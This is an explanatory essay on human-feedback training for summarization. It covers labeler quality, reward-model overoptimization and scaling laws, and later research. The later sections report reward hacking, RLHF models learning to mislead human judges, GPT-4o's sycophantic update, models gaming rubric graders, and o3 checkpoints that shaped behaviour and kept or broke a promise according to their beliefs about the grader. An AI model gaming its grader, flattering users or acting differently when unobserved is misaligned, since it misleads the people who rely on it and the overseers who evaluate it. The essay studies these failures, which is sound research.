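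Labelers then marked their preference and how sure they were on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labelers. The researchers also labeled some comparisons themselves as a check. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, come to office hours or discuss disagreements on video calls. The team fired the weakest performers. To detect drift in the labelers' standards, the team included comparisons between the supervised baseline and the reference summaries in most batches, and found that the standards stayed about the same.

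Trained labelers still disagreed on hard cases. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary covers both the dresses and her trouble with her bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offense. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. When researchers discussed such comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, so much of the disagreement seems to come from one reader noticing points that another missed.

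Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more summaries. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with researchers didn't help.

All this took thousands of hours of labeling and a lot of the researchers' time, and it produced 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than the 60,000 of 2019. So the improvement didn't come from having more labels, and better labels weren't the only cause. The 2020 policies also started from the supervised baseline, and the 2019 results show how much that matters by itself. When Ziegler and colleagues trained from a supervised baseline with their own labelers, the model copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit. In 2020, training on human feedback no longer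 consistently increased copying. By a looser measure, based on overlapping word pairs, copying rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller policy and fell from 49% to 46% for the larger one. Nobody tried to separate the two causes by starting from the supervised baseline and varying only the labeling.

### Were the labelers really lazy?

The 2020 labelers provide a partial test of the shortcut theory. They had training, hourly pay and regular feedback, so if laziness explained the 2019 labelers' preference for copied text, the 2020 labelers shouldn't have shared that preference.

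On news articles, the labelers preferred lead-3, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summaries 5.54. Part of the reason is length, since lead-3 was about 50% longer and covered more. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that lead-3 would still have scored 5.68 at the references' length. They also checked a sample of 143 of these judgments for labeling mistakes. In 20 of them, the labeler had scored lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference, and the labelers' explanations mostly made sense. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article, and ten contained facts that weren't in it.

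The cause is the dataset, whose "summaries" are highlights from the news sites, often written for someone who has already seen the headline. One article is about a Dutch firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary includes the name of the artist who built the robots and the fact that they are made of old car parts, but omits the firm and the event. A labeler gave the reference 3 out of 7 and lead-3 a 7, which seems fair.

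These 20 cases were the most lopsided in the sample, so they don't show that half of all news references contain outside facts. But they undercut the 2019 paper's view that the references were accurate and simply better, and its labelers may have been largely right about news.

On Reddit, by contrast, the trained labelers rated simple copying poorly. In one post, a woman complains that her boyfriend is neglecting his physics PhD and their relationship for the video game DOTA. Copying the opening sentences gives a summary that greets Reddit and says the relationship has been great. That summary got 2 out of 7, while the reference got 7. The 2019 labelers had preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of Reddit posts, which seems unlikely if they were reading carefully.

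Two details weaken the contrast. First, Stiennon and colleagues removed very short references, which were usually poor. In 2019 the references could be any length and the competing summaries were at least 55 tokens long, so some of that 97% may have reflected a reasonable preference for more information. Second, the larger 2020 reward model, which was trained on the trained labelers' judgments, scored the reference above lead-3 only 56% of the time.

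When both Reddit summaries came from the smaller supervised baseline, labelers picked the one with more copied text 58% of the time. The researchers, who had no reason to rush, did so 62% of the time, so a mild preference for copied text isn't a sign of laziness. In a similar test on news, labelers picked the summary with more copied text 50% of the time. The shortcut theory therefore holds up fairly well for Reddit and poorly for news.

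### Judges who try and still get it wrong

The 2020 fixes assume that people can tell good outputs from bad ones if they take the job seriously. That is reasonable for a short Reddit post but less so for harder material. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists choosing a fluent but wrong answer as one of the common errors in preference data.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how accurately motivated judges evaluate model outputs. They hired 35 people through Upwork to check answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer science students to check programs, with ten minutes each. Judges earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but the judges approved a larger share of their wrong outputs.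 For question answering, that share rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another, and for programs it rose from 30% to 48%.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes and the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on the original model's. But they relied on limited checks. In a pilot study, people tested a program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs in training for passing the two easiest tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the judges' tests, much as the 2019 summarizer had learned to pass a check for copying.

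How far this applies to ordinary RLHF is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. They reran one of the three setups with full passages, a newer model and other fixes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human part of the study. The original experiment still shows that paid, attentive people approve many wrong answers when the argument is convincing, but it is poor evidence that a sensibly designed training run would produce a model that makes such arguments.

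Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for the approval of ordinary users has misled people in real products. The clearest example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The early assessment in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial liked the new model, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. As in 2019, the experts had noticed a problem that the raters' approval didn't show.

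Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues had gained nothing from dropping their weaker labelers, but those labelers had trained on a shared definition of a good summary, and there may be no such definition of harm.

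Better incentives are one possible remedy, though their benefit is hard to measure. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to motivate annotators in advance instead of cleaning up their data afterward, and notes that the link between annotation quality and the final model's performance is unclear. The other approach is to make careful checking easier. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large preference dataset, found that people labeled better with language models than alone, especially on tasks like math and code, where a model with tools can verify the answer. Many of the remaining pairs were ambiguous even to trained annotators.

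## What optimizing the reward model gained, and where it failed

Stiennon and colleagues trained their policies using labels they trusted, then asked labelers to compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the reference summaries. Labelers preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred those from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 70% of the time.

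The larger feedback model's summary of the first-date post correctly began with "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach," while the poster's own summary was misleading. Labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 overall and gave this model's summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The model improved most in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

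Some of that advantage came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries than the references. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the labeler's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. For summaries of equal length, the larger model's estimated win rate falls to about 65%. Length also explains about a third of its lead over the supervised baseline. The correction is rough because a longer summary may win by including something the reader needs, and the regression counts this as an effect of length too.

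### From Reddit to news

The feedback models also summarized news articles without any training on them. Labelers scored the results from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, 6.7 billion, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Zero-shot model, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
| Feedback model, 6.7 billion, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
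| Supervised model, 6.7 billion, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summary | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, 11 billion, trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

Training the supervised baseline to imitate Reddit summaries didn't help it summarize news. It did slightly worse than the zero-shot model, which had only seen some example summaries in its prompt. Learning from the labelers' comparisons did help. The feedback model came close to a model of the same size trained on news, and its summaries were only a little over half as long.

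Its score rose by 0.87 points for every extra 100 characters, and the researchers suggest that longer summaries would have scored better. That is plausible, but its summary lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so few were near 300.

No model beat lead-3, the baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. One reviewer asked whether the models were ineffective on news or the dataset was unsuitable for research. The researchers' audit of the references suggests that the dataset was unsuitable. They doubted that the task needs sophisticated methods if lead-3 can match a perfect imitation of the references.

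### What the reviewers objected to

The Reddit result doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations, because Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test that. They argue that comparisons are more likely to scale to tasks where writing a good example takes great skill or a lot of time. That may be right, but summarizing Reddit posts isn't such a task, since most people can write a decent 40-word summary of one.

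NeurIPS reviewers of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the conference version of the paper, raised other problems. One saw "very little novelty in the sense of machine learning," since the main techniques came from the 2019 paper. Another noted that the larger model required 320 GPU-days, which put the system out of reach for many researchers, and that the team had presumably done many such runs. The same reviewer called such computing demands a fact of life in 2020.

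Reviewers also wanted more comparisons with other summarizers. The team answered in the paper that its budget for human evaluation was limited. The closest earlier system, PEGASUS, had only 500 million parameters, and human judges had rated its summaries below the reference summaries.

The reviewers who accepted the 2020 paper did so mainly for its results, its careful human evaluation and the dataset of comparisons it released. One raised their score from 2 to 6 and admitted to having "completely underestimated this work." That seems fair, because few readers of the 2019 paper could have known that the same method would produce summaries that beat human-written ones.

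### What the reward model had learned

The researchers tested the reward models on pairs of summaries where they knew which one was better. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The swap would barely change a summary's ROUGE score, which is based on counting matching words.

In another test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. Other labelers, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 85.6% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 83.7% of the time. The two rates were nearly equal for edits that lengthened the summary. For edits that shortened it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 66.0% of the time, while labelers preferred it 76.2% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 62.6% and 76.4%.) So the reward model favored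 longer summaries more than the labelers did.

The reward models made a stranger error on summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from this forum, the smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. A likely reason is that about two-thirds of the dataset concerns relationships, where posters usually do want advice.

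Doubling the number of comparisons made reward models about 1.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting labelers' choices, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds only about 3 points. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because labelers disagree with each other. On pairs written by the larger feedback model, two labelers agreed 60% of the time, and the larger reward model agreed with a labeler 62% of the time.

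### Training too hard on the score

A reward model's bias toward long summaries or pleas for advice does limited harm when the model is ranking ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it shifts the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including summaries that it scores highly by mistake.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model by training several policies with different values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. They used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about three-quarters as many comparisons as the final one. A lower β lets the policy reach higher scores and move further from the supervised baseline. The KL divergence from that baseline was 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references, and the researchers checked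 the reward model's predicted win rates against the results.

At first, the predicted and real win rates both rose. With more optimization, the predicted rate kept rising while the real one fell. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so labelers tended to like a summary less when the reward model scored it higher.

The most extreme policy was about 250 nats from the baseline. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby." All eight of its summaries printed in the paper contain "negatively effecting" and "dumbass" and end with a plea such as "pls halp." The summaries still give the rough gist of the posts, unlike the pure gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty. The pleas look like an exaggerated version of the "What should I do?" error, though the paper doesn't test this.

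The final policies stayed much closer to the baseline, at 18 nats for the smaller and 14 for the larger. They were also trained against a better reward model. Its training data included about 17,600 new comparisons, and by the paper's breakdown about 12,000 of these included a summary from a policy trained against the earlier reward model. The new reward model was therefore trained on many of the outputs that the old one scored wrongly. The paper doesn't repeat the experiment with the final reward model, so it is unclear how much further these policies could safely have moved from the baseline.

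### Choosing the best of N

A simpler way to optimize a score needs no training. In best-of-N, the supervised baseline writes N summaries, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the baseline has an exact formula:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Selection depends only on how the outputs rank, so an output that beats a fraction u of the baseline's outputs becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs gives the divergence, log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 64, log N is 4.16 and (N−1)/N is 0.98, so the divergence is 3.2 nats. It grows slowly with N, reaching only 5.2 nats at N = 512, and a divergence of 18 nats would take about 180 million summaries per post.

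When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy was further from the baseline in KL divergence. A given KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N with N up to 2,048 to compare their reward models with ROUGE. Summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner and at a substantially lower level of human preference. A learned reward can be overoptimized too, but summaries improve more before that happens. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries got better. Its choices matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs from the supervised baselines but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the feedback model.

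### Fitting a curve to the decline

Human labels were too expensive to measure the decline in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

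Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The first term is the gain from optimization, and b sets how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b, so halving b doubles both. When the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, the policy is no better than the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times.

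Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could be optimized further against them before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy started with a higher score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

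Two kinds of error help explain the shape. The first is random noise in the reward model's scores. Choosing high-scoring outputs partly means choosing ones whose scores are too high by chance, so quality improves less than predicted, but with well-behaved noise it never declines. A decline requires the second kind of error, a rule such as "longer is better" that works on ordinary outputs and fails on extreme ones. Gao and colleagues think this second kind causes most of the decline.

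Their results also weaken the usual case for the KL penalty. Changing the penalty's strength didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this could depend on their settings, and PPO's own limit on each update was still slowing the policy's drift. The main limitation is the gold model, which can be used to measure how a small reward model departs from a large one, but not to find where the labelers whose judgments trained the large one were wrong.

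### When it happens, and what helps

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

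A practical question is how far a policy can move for a given number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model in which the quality of outputs follows a bell curve. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The best of n random draws from a bell curve beats the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, and M comparisons are enough to identify the best output only among a number of outputs that grows with M. Moving the policy more than about log M nats from its starting point therefore brings no further reliable gain and risks overoptimization. Doubling the safe distance requires squaring the number of comparisons. For the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 paper, log M is about 11, which is not far from the final policies'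 14 to 18 nats, though this may be a coincidence. The full rule multiplies M by a factor p, which is at most 1 and reflects how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The value of p is unknown for the 2020 data.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fit far better than growth proportional to M or √M, but with the smallest reward model they couldn't tell √(log M) from log M. The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled outputs. Nobody has yet checked the rule with full policy training or human labelers.

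Most remedies either restrain the policy or improve the reward model. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, says that restraining the policy often gives up possible gains, that averaging several reward models is only partly effective, and that uncertainty-based methods are often too complex to be practical.

Another approach is to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's current outputs. Collecting fresh labels, as in 2020, does this but costs money. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead uses the existing labels to correct the reward model for the current policy, and reports a higher final reward where ordinary PPO stalled. It also argues that even unlimited labels on the starting model's outputs may not be enough to reach the best policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a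 reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Its method updates the reward model during training with information from the policy's internal states, which look different when the policy is exploiting an error.

### Do current models still exploit their graders?

Replacing the reward model with a language model and a list of criteria hasn't ended the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading each answer against a rubric. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regraded the trained model's answers to a separate set of test questions. The scores Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while those from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. If Sonnet were just a consistently harsher grader, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall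 while GPT-4o mini's rose.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. In the science version of the test, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without this change, and still fell 16.4 to 18 points with it.

A better grader doesn't fix a bad rubric either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports cases where strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they judged without it. The trained model had improved mainly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness.

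Released products have shown milder versions of the same problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favored answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, partly because some of the model's own outputs became training data for later versions. Like "pls halp," the goblins were a verbal habit that the reward happened to favor, but they were harder to notice because the answers were otherwise good.

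In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. There is now some evidence that models take their graders into account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership wants another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones.

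The same happened with honesty in a test where the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more at the late checkpoint than early in training. These were unfinished models, and the invented graders weren't necessarily learned reward models. But a model that behaves this way could do well when people compare its outputs with a reference, as they did in the 2020 test, and still behave differently when it expects nobody to grade it.
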